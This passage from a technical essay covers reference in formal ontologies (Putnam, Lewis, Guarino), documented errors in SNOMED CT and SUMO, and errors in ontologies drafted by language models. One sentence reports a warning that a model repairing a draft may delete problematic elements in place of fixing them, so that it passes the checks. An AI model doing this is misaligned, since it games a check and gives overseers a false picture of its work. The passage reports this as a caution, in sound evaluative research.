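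"On" and "under" differ in which set they assign to each world. A conceptual relation records this assignment, but a set of intended models does not. Guarino acknowledges this loss in general terms, calling such a set "only a weak characterization" of a conceptualization. These models exclude some absurd interpretations but do not give the meaning of the words.

Adding a fact to the ontology does not settle whether "on" means "on" or "under". Suppose the red block, a, is resting on the blue block, b, and the ontology includes the fact on(a, b). If only the meaning of "on" changed to "under", the fact would mean that red is under blue, which is false. But if "a" also came to name the blue block and "b" the red block, the fact would mean that blue is under red, which is true in exactly the worlds where red is on blue. Possible worlds therefore do not distinguish the two readings either.

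This example keeps the words but changes what they stand for. The reasoner's result is still the same, as it was in the renaming argument, which changed the words under a fixed interpretation.

### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied this kind of reinterpretation to language as a whole. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, was arguing against metaphysical realism, the view that even a scientific theory that passed every possible test might still be false. The argument runs as follows:

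1. Suppose that scientists have an ideal theory. It meets every theoretical constraint, such as being consistent and simple, and every operational constraint, which means that it agrees with everything anyone can observe.
2. Suppose that first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", can express the theory. Suppose also that the world contains infinitely many things and that the theory implies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* lists these assumptions separately.
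3. Because the theory is consistent, it has a logical model. Standard theorems guarantee that one of its models has as many members as there are things in the world.
4. Match each member of that model with a different thing in the world. Let every symbol stand for the things matched with whatever it stood for in the model. The theory is now true of the world.
5. Choose the matching so that names for observable things refer to those very things, and so that words such as "red" and "touches" apply to them correctly. This reading then agrees with every observation.
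6. If theoretical and operational constraints are all that make a reading the intended one, this reading is intended.
7. The ideal theory is therefore true on an intended reading, so it makes no sense to suppose that it is false. It also has many such readings, which disagree about what its words refer to.

In this version, step 5 partly protects words for observable things from reinterpretation. Putnam then repeats the argument with sensations as the only observations, which removes that protection even for "cat" and "dog". One reading makes "cat" refer to dogs and "dog" refer to cats, and adjusts all the other words so that the same sentences are true.

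Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument needs very little mathematics. A copy of a model, with different things in the same pattern, satisfies the same sentences as the original. Any world with enough things in it can supply a copy. Lewis also notes that this reasoning works for any consistent theory, not just ideal ones.

If the world contains enough things, the symbols of any consistent ontology can therefore be interpreted so that every axiom is true of real things, including Trial ⊑ Judge. To call that axiom false, we need a reason to reject this interpretation, so the argument depends on step 6.

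Guarino's ontological commitment appears to provide the reason, since ℑ assigns the relation of being on something to the symbol "on". Putnam considers a similar move, stating in a second language that "cat" refers to cats. This statement excludes the wrong reading only if the second language's words already have their intended meanings. Similarly, ℑ works for readers who understand the English word "on". A developer who wrote ℑ into the file as further axioms would add more symbols that need interpretation.

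Richer axioms are useful despite this limit. Guarino (2009), in *The Ontological Level*, observes that formulas rely on natural-language words "to convey meanings we have not explicitly stated", and proposes stating more of those meanings. Ordinary logic treats "apple" and "red" as the same sort of predicate, so it doesn't distinguish a red thing that is an apple from an apple that is red. Guarino would mark "apple" as a sortal, a term that comes with a way to tell its instances apart and follow them through time. "Red" normally doesn't provide one, although it may name a kind of thing for a painter who labels a paint "apple red". Marking the difference raises precision and rules out some misreadings, but not all, since "sortal" is also a symbol that can be misread.

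### What could fix the reference

Many philosophers reply that causes connect words to things. On one version of this view, a term refers to the main source of the beliefs that people express with it. "Cat" refers to cats because cats cause most of the beliefs that people express with that word. Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", because the word "causes" in that theory has as many readings as any other word.

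Lewis thinks this answer confuses two requirements. The first is that the intended reading must make the causal theory true, which is as easy to satisfy as Putnam claims. The second, which is the one causal theorists mean, is that the reading must conform to the actual causal connections, whatever anybody says about them. Lewis concedes that someone can keep the dispute going forever by asking what each word of the reply refers to, but adds that winning the dispute this way would not make that person right.

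In the blocks example, adding an axiom that says what causes each record of "on" only adds more symbols, while installing a camera that creates the record on(a, b) when it detects the red block on the blue one connects the record to the actual blocks. The camera alone doesn't settle what the names refer to, because red is on blue in exactly the situations where blue is under red, so "a" could still refer to the blue block if "on" meant "under". If a scanner produces the name "a" by reading a barcode on the red block, that interpretation no longer fits the causes.

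These connections belong to the camera and the scanner, so a copy of the ontology file does not include them. They are also harder to provide for a class such as Judge, which depends on legal appointments that a camera cannot detect. Putnam mentions a further difficulty, which is that textbooks may be the main cause of most people's beliefs about electrons. A language model that drafts an ontology from text is in a comparable position, because any connection between its word "judge" and actual judges comes through what people have written about them.

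Putnam's own solution is that use fixes meaning. On this view, people understand a language when they know how to check its sentences, and they need no further step to attach the words to things. The reading that swaps cats and dogs is unintended because we do not use "cat" to refer to dogs. Putnam accepts a major concession in giving up the idea that truth is wholly independent of what people could verify.

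The practical part of this reply does not depend on accepting that drawback. The developers of the courthouse ontology could write down how a clerk decides whether someone is a judge, such as by checking a register of appointments. *What is an Ontology?* treats documentation as part of an ontology, which it defines as a document whose vocabulary, annotations and axioms together let a competent user work out the intended interpretation. A label such as "Judge" then helps readers by connecting the symbol to an established use of an English word.

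For Lewis, the missing constraint comes from the things words refer to. Some classes, such as silver things, follow real similarities in nature, while others are arbitrary collections. Lewis describes an object made up of the coffee in a cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and a left shoe. Words can refer to such things, but such things are less "eligible" to be what a word means. The intended reading is the one that best balances having eligible referents against making people's overall theory true. Williams (2007) considers this the best available reply for philosophers who hold that words mean whatever the best interpretation of a language assigns to them.

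The reply requires the substantial claim that classes are real and that nature divides them into natural and arbitrary ones. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, which shares its title with Lewis's paper, calls this position "anti-nominalism". Lewis embraces the claim and argues that physics already depends on it, since physicists try to discover which properties are fundamental.

Eligibility rules out only some unintended readings of a formal ontology. It counts against a reading on which "Judge" refers to a random assortment of shoes and sparrows. It does not seem to favour "on" over "under", since neither relation is more natural than the other. The courthouse axioms are also true of triangles, polygons and circles, and eligibility may even favour that wrong reading, since a triangle is arguably a more natural kind of thing than a judge. Lewis says that a sensible realist will not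 demand perfect determinacy, but "on" and "under" are opposites, and a robot that confused them would build the wrong tower.

These replies all place the decisive constraint outside the axioms. They differ on what it is, but a reviewer can call Trial ⊑ Judge false without settling that question. Lewis argues that Putnam's conclusion is so incredible that some constraint must exist, even if no one can identify it. English speakers know what trials and judges are, and the practical tests of an ontology's meaning draw on this kind of knowledge.

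### Objections to the definition

Guarino, Daniel Oberle and Steffen Staab developed the 1998 account in a widely cited 2009 handbook chapter. They defined an ontology as a logical theory whose models approximate the intended models "as well as possible". Neuhaus had long considered this the best available definition, but *On the Definition of 'Ontology'* (2017) gives six reasons why it fails. Precision and correctness both compare the models an ontology admits with the intended ones, so these objections could also undermine the classification of errors.

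Neuhaus first objects that the definition assumes first-order logic, whereas most ontologies use OWL. An OWL 2 model has a different mathematical structure from a first-order model, with ten components instead of three. Taken literally, the definition therefore gives an OWL ontology no intended models. The best OWL ontology would then be an inconsistent one, because it also has no models. Developers could repair this by defining intended models separately for OWL. Neuhaus considers that straightforward but contrary to the chapter's philosophy that concepts are independent of any language. The repair is enough for classifying errors, which requires only that the admitted and intended models be of the same type.

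The phrase "as well as possible" causes a different problem. If developers find a missing axiom and add it, the new version approximates the intended models better than the old one. The old version therefore did not approximate them as well as possible, so by the definition it was never an ontology. Almost no existing ontology would qualify. Precision and correctness are matters of degree and do not depend on the phrase. Neuhaus notes that the 1998 definition lacks it, and *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) also leaves it out when restating the definition.

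The next objection is more serious for the numbers. The 2009 definition gives all intended models the same domain, which has to contain everything that could possibly exist in the subject area. Neuhaus imagines an ontology of subway systems whose domain includes every possible passenger, train and platform, and has exactly 314,159,265,359 members. Every intended model then has that many members, so the developers should try to add an axiom that states the total, even though no developer means any such thing by "passenger".

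The scores, however, change with the size of the domain. The axiom that "on" never holds in both directions has a precision of 3/3 for two blocks but 19/27 for three. If every size is allowed, there are infinitely many intended models and infinitely many models of the axiom, so the ratios are undefined. Guarino's 2004 essay had already restricted the formulas to finite domains.

The distinction between weak and strong axioms still holds because it does not depend on counting models. Axioms are too strong if they exclude at least one intended model, and too weak if they admit at least one unintended model. One example is enough to establish either fault, whatever the size of the domain. The circle of three blocks proves that Guarino's two axioms are too weak, even without a count of the other 20 models.

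Neuhaus's remaining objections concern where intended models come from. The 2009 chapter says that conceptualizations are typically in people's minds, but Neuhaus objects that nobody's mind contains every possible state of a subway system and a list of the passengers in each. Neuhaus also reports being unable to tell an aspen from a birch, despite knowing that they are different kinds of deciduous tree with white bark. If the concept of an aspen were a rule that picks out the aspens in every possible world, having the concept should be enough to recognise them. Studying the leaves would improve Neuhaus's concept without changing which trees are aspens.

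People who lack such knowledge rely on experts, and large ontologies depend on many experts. No one person's conceptualization covers all of the Gene Ontology, a large biological ontology. Each contributor knows their own part well but may understand the other parts poorly or not at all. A reviewer of Neuhaus's paper suggested that the conceptualization might belong to the group. Neuhaus replies that this raises the question of how a group's conceptualization relates to those of its members.

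These objections refute the idea that the intended models are a complete list in the author's head, but an expert can find errors without such a list. The expert can show that an axiom is too strong by recognising one legitimate situation that it excludes, or that the axioms are too weak by recognising one illegitimate situation that they admit. To show that a vocabulary is too poor, the expert needs two situations that call for different descriptions but receive the same one, such as the resting block and the hanging block.

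The classification does not apply where experts have not decided what a word means. The grafted cutting may be such a case. If so, the axiom that no plant is part of a plant is neither right nor wrong about it until the developers choose a meaning for "plant". If two groups of experts use the word differently, the same axiom can be too strong for one group and correct for the other.

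## Errors in human-written ontologies that reasoners did not flag

Large human-written ontologies contain some axioms that are too weak and others that are too strong, and two of these ontologies give a baseline for judging drafts by language models. SNOMED CT is a medical terminology that hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, covers general concepts such as objects, processes and plans. People found the errors described below by comparing the axioms with outside knowledge, not by finding contradictions among the axioms.

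### Parts and wholes in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT's developers write a definition for each new class, and a reasoner works out where the class belongs in the hierarchy. *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, by Baader, Schulz and colleagues, explains that the developers chose EL, a description logic with few operators, which lets a reasoner arrange the whole terminology in under a minute. But EL cannot express the rule that a part of a part is a part of the whole. Given that fingers are parts of hands and hands are parts of upper limbs, the reasoner would not conclude that fingers are parts of upper limbs.

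The developers worked around this limit by giving each body part three classes, known as a structure-entire-part triple.

| Class | Members |
|---|---|
| Entire hand | Whole hands |
| Hand part | Anything that is part of a hand but not a whole hand, such as a finger |
| Hand structure | Whole hands and all their parts |

"Entire hand" and "Hand part" are both subclasses of "Hand structure". To record that fingers are parts of hands, an author makes "Finger structure" a subclass of "Hand part". Doing the same for hands and upper limbs produces a chain:

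Entire finger ⊑ Finger structure ⊑ Hand part ⊑ Hand structure ⊑ Upper limb part ⊑ Upper limb structure

Subsumption carries along such a chain in any description logic, so the reasoner can now infer that every finger is an upper limb part.

The triples also let ontology authors control which medical facts carry over from part to whole. Seyed, Rector and colleagues, in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, point out that a disorder of a part usually counts as a disorder of the whole. For example, myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is a kind of carditis, an inflammation of the heart. But amputating a finger is not a kind of hand amputation. Readers of everyday medical language are expected to know this difference, but a formal definition has to state it. The definition of "Injury to hand" should therefore give its location as "Hand structure", and the definition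 of "Amputation of hand" should use "Entire hand".

Suppose that an author defines "Amputation of finger" correctly, as an amputation located in an entire finger, but defines "Amputation of upper limb" as an amputation located in an upper limb structure. The reasoner then argues as follows:

1. Every amputation of a finger is located in an entire finger.
2. By the chain above, every entire finger is an upper limb structure.
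3. Every amputation of a finger is therefore located in an upper limb structure, which makes it an amputation of an upper limb.

In this example, a search for patients who had lost an arm would also return patients who had lost a finger. Baader and colleagues use it to warn that the triples work only if ontology authors apply them with very strict discipline. The resulting errors depend on which definition has the wrong link. If only "Amputation of finger" used the structure class, the loss of a fingertip would count as the loss of a finger, but neither would count as the loss of an arm.

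SNOMED International's *Naming Convention for SEP Model* requires every name for an entire body part to include the word "entire", but it lets synonyms for the structure class omit "structure". "Thumb" alone is therefore a name for the structure class, which includes pieces of thumbs. An author who looks up "Thumb" to define an amputation could easily pick the wrong class.

A consistency check cannot catch the mistake, because an ontology in plain EL is always consistent and coherent. EL has no negation, so every EL axiom holds in an interpretation with one element that belongs to every class and is related to itself by every property.

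Adding more expressive axioms would help only if they were the right ones. Seyed and colleagues found no axioms in SNOMED CT that make the "entire" and "part" classes disjoint, although the theory behind the triples assumes that they are. Adding those axioms would not expose the amputation error, since "Upper limb structure" contains both entire limbs and parts of limbs. The ontology would also need axioms that limit an amputation to one location and require the location of an upper limb amputation to be an entire upper limb. The finger would then have to be both an entire limb and a part of one, so "Amputation of finger" would be unsatisfiable. But an author who thought to add the axiom about entire limbs would probably have written the definition correctly.

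Baader and colleagues proposed replacing the triples with two location relations in a richer logic. An ordinary location carries over from a part to the whole, and an exact location does not. This removes two auxiliary classes for every body part, but ontology developers still have to choose the right relation. If they define "Amputation of upper limb" with the ordinary relation, the finger amputation is again classified under it.

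### Diabetes as a disease of the abdomen

In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) examined the hierarchy derived by the reasoner to see whether two practical projects could use it. They concentrated on the Core Problem List Subset. According to the US National Library of Medicine, it contains about 5,000 SNOMED CT concepts and is based on the terms that account for 95% of usage at seven large healthcare institutions.

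The errors affected some of the most common diagnoses. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. These axioms were too strong, because they ruled out the normal case of a foot artery lying outside the abdomen. Other definitions were too weak, so SNOMED CT did not classify myocardial infarction (heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease, the group of heart conditions caused by poor blood supply.

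Rector and colleagues traced each anomaly to its source, which could be an isolated slip, a conclusion that the reasoner had spread through the hierarchy, or a fault in the general scheme for writing definitions. Most of the problems were systematic, and some came from the scheme for anatomy. To confirm a diagnosis, they changed the suspected cause, ran the reasoner again and checked that the change had the intended effects and no others. The wrong conclusions followed logically from the definitions, so someone with medical knowledge had to recognise them as wrong. After that, the reasoner was the best tool for repairing them, and in many cases they could not have found the root cause without it.

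The study took less than three person-months, and Rector and colleagues describe it as preliminary and not exhaustive. It is good evidence that serious errors existed, but not of how common they were. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008), an earlier paper, supports the finding about anatomy. It compared the terminology with DOLCE, a formal ontology of very general categories, and also found subclass links mixed up with other relations, mostly "part of".

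SNOMED CT's developers have since revised much of the relevant anatomy. *What is the abdomen?* (Brown, Gao and Clunie, 2021) describes a manual review of the classes for the trunk, starting from the January 2019 release. Experts disagreed about what "abdomen" means. Two of the reference vocabularies that the developers consulted exclude the pelvis from the abdomen, and two others include it, so the developers had to settle on meanings before they could judge whether a link was correct. They created separate classes for the different regions, ran the reasoner, read through the disorders and procedures that had moved, and repeated the process.

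Even this review missed one use of the word "abdomen". After the developers released the first changes, an outside expert told them that the new anatomy did not suit some scans. Radiologists who order a scan of the abdomen usually mean the full thickness of the body at that level, without the pelvis. Brown and colleagues report that the developers added another set of classes for these cross-sections and checked the results again.

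Some known irregularities remain. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*, a training guide based on the January 2026 editorial guide, still describes the triples. According to the guide, the tissue around the kidney is a "kidney structure" although it is not part of the kidney. The developers placed it there deliberately so that an abscess in this tissue would count as a renal abscess. This breaks their own definition of a structure class, and SNOMED International plans to remove such exceptions.

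### How hierarchy errors change patient searches

Rector and colleagues argued that software has to follow the axioms literally, even if clinicians would ignore a strange classification several steps up the hierarchy. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in the health records of about 7 million people in the United States. A search for a diagnosis returns everyone with that diagnosis or any of its subtypes, so a missing subclass link can leave patients out of the results and a wrong one can add patients who don't belong.

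The study used 407 missing links and 48 wrong ones, all still uncorrected in the September 2023 US edition. These errors are of many kinds, not just confusions of part and whole. The table gives four examples, with the number of patients a search for the broader class returned and the number it would return with that one link corrected.

| Narrower class | Broader class | Fault | Patients returned | After repair |
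|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis of knee | Arthritis of knee | Link missing | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Cerebellar ataxic gait | Cerebellar gait | Link missing | 33,246 | 33,249 |
| Toxic encephalopathy | Toxic metabolic encephalopathy | Link wrong | 192,904 | 153,319 |
| Finding of thought content | Disturbance in content of thought | Link wrong | 212,681 | 8 |

A researcher who searched for arthritis of the knee would have found only 7% of the relevant patients. The missing link for cerebellar gait, an unsteady walk caused by damage to part of the brain, lost three people out of more than 33,000. The logical fault is the same in both cases, and the difference in its effects is visible only in the patient data. Fewer patients also tend to be missed higher in the hierarchy, because broader searches may reach the same patients by other routes. Searches for "Arthritis of knee" and all the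 classes above it still found, on average, 87% of the patients they should have.

The SNOMED CT entry for toxic metabolic encephalopathy, a brain disorder, resembles the herbivore definition that confused "and" with "or". SNOMED CT classified both toxic encephalopathy and metabolic encephalopathy as kinds of toxic metabolic encephalopathy, as if the name meant "toxic or metabolic". The experts whose judgements Hao and colleagues used rejected both links. They wanted the combined condition classified as a kind of toxic encephalopathy, which fits the reading "toxic and metabolic".

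The search for these errors began with the English names, which reasoners do not use. In a series of earlier studies, the research group wrote programs that looked for patterns suggesting an error, often by comparing the wording of two names. For instance, if osteoarthritis is a kind of arthritis, then "osteoarthritis of knee" should be a kind of "arthritis of knee". Such patterns do not always indicate an error, so one or two experts judged a sample of the suggestions from each study. In one study, a physician confirmed 89 of 100 randomly chosen suggestions from a list of 3,228. If that sample was representative, the list contained nearly 2,900 missing links, far more than the 407 in the patient study.

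Hao and colleagues also report statistically significant losses for both kinds of error. They tested whether the median search result was worse than perfect, but a missing link can never make a search better than perfect. They also obtained similar results with randomly chosen links. The patient counts for individual links are therefore more informative than the test.

By September 2023, the developers had repaired many of the errors from the earlier studies. They had added 368 of the 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in releases from 2015 to 2022, and removed 19 of 67 wrong links in the March 2022 release.

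### Testing SUMO against a dictionary

SUMO's axioms use a more expressive logic than SNOMED CT's and include many disjointness statements, so a reasoner has more chances to find a conflict. *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet* (Álvez, Lucio and Rigau, 2017) tested Adimen-SUMO, a translation of SUMO's core into 7,437 axioms of first-order logic. The tests come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and records relations between the meanings. An existing mapping connects each WordNet meaning to a term in SUMO.

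WordNet records, for example, that the act of scheduling results in a schedule. The mapping connects the act to SUMO's class Planning and the schedule to its class Plan. From this, Álvez and colleagues generated the statement that some planning has a plan as its result, and paired it with its negation. They produced 7,505 such pairs as competency questions for the ontology. Five theorem provers (reasoners for first-order logic) each had up to ten minutes to prove each statement and each negation from the axioms. A proof of the statement meant that the ontology agreed with WordNet, and a proof of the negation meant that something was wrong. Proofs of both would have shown that the ontology was inconsistent.

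Of the 7,505 pairs, 2,536 tested the mapping and 4,969 tested the ontology's knowledge. The results for the second group were:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved as expected | 1,666 | 33.53% |
| Proved the wrong way | 59 | 1.19% |
| Undecided | 3,244 | 65.28% |

A result can be undecided even when the ontology contains no false statement, because the axioms may leave the question open. For instance, Álvez and colleagues found that the ontology is too weak to rule out a single event being both a birth and a death. In other cases, a proof exists but the provers run out of time. A longer time limit cannot settle every case, because first-order logic, unlike the description logic behind OWL 2, has no procedure that is guaranteed to finish on every question.

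The question may also be faulty. Álvez and colleagues inspected a random sample of 75 pairs by hand. Of these, 51 tested the ontology's knowledge, and the provers had left 32 of the 51 undecided. In 17 of the 32, the mapping connected at least one word to the wrong SUMO term, which made the question senseless. For example, it connected the adjective "homemade" to the process of making something. Another 13 were undecided because the ontology lacked the necessary knowledge or did not match WordNet. In the remaining 2, a proof existed but the provers had not found it.

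For the same reason, each of the 59 wrong-way proofs shows that SUMO, WordNet and the mapping cannot all be right, but the error need not be in SUMO. In one pair that tested the mapping, WordNet treats the verb "kill" and the noun "killing" as names for the same process, but the mapping connects the verb to SUMO's class Death and the noun to its class Killing. The provers showed that these classes are different, as they should be, so the mistake was in the mapping.

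The mapping places coal under the SUMO classes for fossil fuel, mineral and rock. The provers showed that nothing can belong to all three, because the axioms make every fossil fuel a liquid and every rock a solid. Álvez and colleagues count this as a defect in the mapping. However, coal is a solid fossil fuel, so if "fossil fuel" has its usual meaning, the ontology is wrong to make all fossil fuels liquid. The error had caused no contradiction because nothing in the ontology was both a fossil fuel and a rock. Adding a class for coal under both would have caused a contradiction, because Adimen-SUMO also requires every class to have at least one member.

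A proof of the expected answer can also be misleading. The provers proved 19 of the 51 sampled pairs about the ontology's knowledge as expected, but 9 of those 19 involved an incorrect mapping. Even a correct mapping can produce an easy question. WordNet lists "rural area" and "urban area" as opposites, and the mapping connects them to SUMO's classes for geographic areas and cities. The generated statement was that some geographic area is different from every city. The provers could prove this because bodies of water are geographic areas and not cities, so the proof did not test the difference between rural and urban areas. Together, the expected proofs used only about a quarter of the axioms, so they provide no evidence about the rest.

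Álvez and colleagues found no false axioms in any of the proofs they sampled. But the sample happened to include none of the 59 wrong-way proofs, so it is unknown how many of those come from errors in the ontology.

While developing Adimen-SUMO, Álvez and colleagues have corrected more than 100 defective axioms. Using the first version, a single prover gave the expected answer to 325 of the 4,969 questions and the wrong answer to 54. With the later version, it gave 1,117 expected answers and 41 wrong ones. Part of the gain probably comes from new axioms, such as the one that gives every class a member, which makes it easier to prove that things of a certain kind exist.

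## Errors found in ontologies drafted by language models

At Siemens, experts assess the risks of an AI project with a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the system processes personal data. They then apply 63 rules to the answers, and each rule flags a hazard. One rule flags hallucination (fluent but false output) if the system has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (Goyal, Kamath and Sunder, 2026) describes an attempt to automate this work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, translated the rules into OWL axioms, and the reasoner HermiT inferred which hazards applied to a project.

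People had written the rules beforehand, so Goyal and colleagues knew what each axiom was supposed to do. For each rule, they gave the model the Siemens risk ontology, the rule in ordinary language and one finished axiom as an example. They then checked that the ontology was still consistent, that HermiT derived the expected hazards for a test project, and that nothing had moved into the wrong class. If a check failed, the model received the reasoner's output and tried again. Every axiom needed at least one correction.

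### The chatbot that became a hazard

The test project was an imaginary personnel department chatbot that runs without supervision, learns from employees' personal data and produces text. The model produced three successive versions of the hallucination rule. In the table, RiskySystem is shorthand for the rule's conditions, which cover all AI systems that have an AI model and produce text, audio, images or video.

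| Draft | Axiom | In English |
|---|---|---|
| First | HallucinationRiskProfile ≡ RiskySystem | The risk profile is the class of all such systems. |
| Second | RiskySystem ⊑ HallucinationHazard | Every such system is a hallucination hazard. |
| Third | RiskySystem ⊑ ∃hasRelevantHazard.{Hallucination} | Every such system has hallucination as a relevant hazard. |

The braces in the third draft form a class with a single member, the individual called Hallucination.

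The second draft treats a system that has a hazard as the hazard itself. It classifies anything that has an AI model and produces text as a hallucination hazard, so HermiT inferred that the chatbot is one. The inference is valid and creates no inconsistency for HermiT to report, but a search for hazards would return the chatbot, and a search for the chatbot's hazards would return nothing.

An axiom that no AI system is a hazard would have made the ontology inconsistent once it contained the chatbot. Without a project in the file, even that axiom might not have exposed the mistake. Combined with the rule intended to flag chatbots, it would mean that no AI system both has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video, so chatbots could not exist. The ontology would still be consistent, because other AI systems could exist. It could also be coherent, because coherence concerns named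 classes and the second draft gives its conditions no name. In that case, the reasoner would have reported no fault.

Goyal and colleagues give a less convincing account of the first draft. The model reused the class name HallucinationRiskProfile for an individual to link a project to its hazard. They report that HermiT rejected the result as inconsistent, and they attribute this to a rule that OWL 2 DL, the version of OWL 2 based on description logic, keeps the names of classes and individuals separate.

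The original OWL DL did not allow one name to serve as both a class and an individual. OWL 2, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2009, allows this, and the practice is called punning. An interpretation assigns the name a set as a class and a single thing as an individual, and neither choice restricts the other. Renaming the individual would therefore not change whether the ontology is consistent. If HermiT did find a contradiction, something else in the file must have caused it, or the loading software may have mishandled the shared name. Goyal and colleagues print neither the whole draft nor HermiT's message, so the cause remains unknown.

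### The rule that did not fire

The model made another error when it described a project from its documentation. It recorded the project's outputs as members of the general class Modality instead of Text or Audio. The hallucination rule applies to systems that produce text, audio, images or video. Membership in Modality did not establish that the outputs were any of these, so HermiT did not derive the hazard.

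Under the open-world assumption, HermiT's failure to derive the hazard left open whether the project had it. The Siemens system, however, presents the derived hazards as the project's risk profile, so a project with a vaguely recorded output looks the same as one with no risk of hallucination. A person reading the results might notice a chatbot listed among the hazards, but is much less likely to notice a hazard missing from a list of dozens.

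An extra axiom could repair this case. If the ontology stated that every modality is text, audio, image or video, HermiT could derive the hazard without identifying the modality. It still could not apply a rule that covers only audio.

Goyal and colleagues group the model's errors into five types and list how each came to light.

| Error | What happened | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared name | A class and an individual had the same name. | HermiT |
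| Wrong address | An import address differed by a "#", so the import failed without a warning. | Importing the file into Protégé, an ontology editor |
| Wrong classification | The chatbot became a hazard. | HermiT and a test project |
| Record too general | An output counted as a modality but not as text or audio. | A rule that did not fire |
| Everything in one file | The model mixed general axioms with the data for one project. | Reasoning in the database that was to store the ontology |

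Goyal and colleagues write in their abstract that four of the five types are invisible in the written syntax and "detectable only by a formal reasoner". In their table, however, only the shared name is listed as detected by HermiT alone. Their explanation of that error conflicts with OWL 2, and a short script could also find it by listing every name that appears in both roles. HermiT derived the chatbot's wrong classification, but recognising it as wrong required a test project and an expectation about the result. The silent rule was found because someone expected a hazard that did not appear. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a local reasoner accepts the single file.

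Their introduction is more accurate than their abstract. They write there that only test profiles designed by experts can detect the wrong classification and the overly general record.

For validation, they tested 50 axioms on two such profiles, one for the imaginary chatbot, which they had designed to trigger as many rules as possible, and one for a real voice assistant. HermiT derived 42 hazards for the chatbot and 11 for the voice assistant. They report that every result for 15 representative axioms matched the experts' assessment.

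That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. All 15 hazards apply to the chatbot, so an axiom that fired for every AI system would still have given the right result there. Only the voice assistant could reveal false alarms among the 15, because 8 of them do not apply to it. Of the full 50 axioms, eight did not fire because their conditions, such as web scraping or the use of biometric output, were absent. This was correct, but an axiom with a faulty condition would also not have fired. Testing these eight properly would require a project that meets their conditions. Goyal and colleagues also give examples of errors without reporting how often each type occurred.

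### Drafts that passed the reasoners

In *Extended NeOn-GPT*, Fathallah, Das and colleagues (2026) count the errors in 16 ontologies produced by their NeOn-GPT system. They ran the system once with each of four language models on each of four subjects: wine, cheminformatics, environmental microbiology and sewer networks. The models were GPT-4o and Mistral Large from 2024, and Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp from 2025. The researchers also examined the drafts before any repair to measure what the checks contributed.

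| Fault | Drafts affected before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| At least one syntax error | 14 of 16 | 0 |
| Logically inconsistent | 7 of 16 | 0 |
| At least one pitfall that OOPS! rates as critical | 14 of 16 | 0 |

The last row follows the paper's table of results, although the figure in its text is 13. Nine drafts were consistent before repair, and seven of those had at least one critical pitfall. The consistency figures need some caution because reasoners normally cannot load a file that does not parse.

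The two most common pitfalls each affected 11 drafts. In the main text, Fathallah and colleagues describe them as undeclared inverse relations and missing domains or ranges. (A domain axiom states what kinds of thing can have a relation, and a range axiom states what kinds of thing the relation can point to.) But the official definitions, which they give in an appendix, describe wrongly declared inverses and relations with several domains or ranges. The difference matters because a missing axiom only makes an ontology weaker, while a wrong one can lead the reasoner to false conclusions.

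Suppose a draft of the courthouse ontology gave presidesOver two ranges, Trial and Hearing, in separate axioms. The intended meaning is probably that people preside over trials or hearings. But OWL combines the two axioms with "and", so anything presided over must be both a trial and a hearing. The herbivore definition contains the same mistake. A reasoner would report an inconsistency only if the ontology also stated that no trial is a hearing. The ontology would then have no models, because Ana has to preside over something.

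The flags from OOPS! are only reasons to look again, and the counts do not rest on experts' judgements of individual axioms.

A draft can also come out of the repair loop with no critical flags and still contain very doubtful axioms. GPT-4o's wine ontology declares 72 of its 80 relations symmetric (if one thing has the relation to another, the second also has it to the first) and 72 reflexive (everything has the relation to itself). The expert-made Stanford Wine Ontology has 16 relations, of which one is symmetric and none is reflexive. Fathallah and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o applied both properties in bulk to the same relations.

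Declaring relations reflexive could have severe consequences. Suppose GPT-4o's relation hasFlavor was among the 72 reflexive ones, and another axiom stated that only wines have flavours. In OWL, a reflexive relation holds between every single thing and itself, so every winery, grape, region and bottle would have itself as a flavour and would therefore be a wine. The ontology could still be consistent, because the one-thing interpretation also satisfies all axioms that declare relations symmetric or reflexive or give them domains and ranges.

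Other counts suggest that models filled quotas. DeepSeek's wine ontology and Llama's cheminformatics ontology each have exactly five functional, five transitive, five symmetric and five reflexive relations. NeOn-GPT's prompts may explain part of this pattern, because a separate prompt for each property asks the model to add axioms of that type where they are meaningful. In the three subjects where the expert ontology has no reflexive relations, 11 of the 12 drafts have some.

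The repaired ontologies all passed, but Fathallah and colleagues warn that a language model may remove a problematic element instead of correcting it, so an ontology could become consistent by covering less of its subject. They base this warning on earlier work about repairing web pages, and they do not report how many axioms each repair deleted. The 16 passes could therefore be the result of correction, deletion, or both.

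### An impossible class and a zero

Lisena, Plu and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in AI-Generated Ontologies* (2026), tried to prevent errors during drafting rather than repair them afterwards. Their system builds an ontology in six stages, checks the format of the output at each stage, and avoids the more complicated OWL axioms. They do not name the language model they used, so readers can date the results only by the paper's year.

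A second program searched two of the system's ontologies for 19 kinds of pitfall. One ontology has 361 classes and comes from company reports by Bouygues, LVMH and Nestlé. The other has 601 classes and comes from 30 short BBC documents. Depending on the pitfall, the program used database queries, a reasoner, measures of name similarity, or a language model as a judge.

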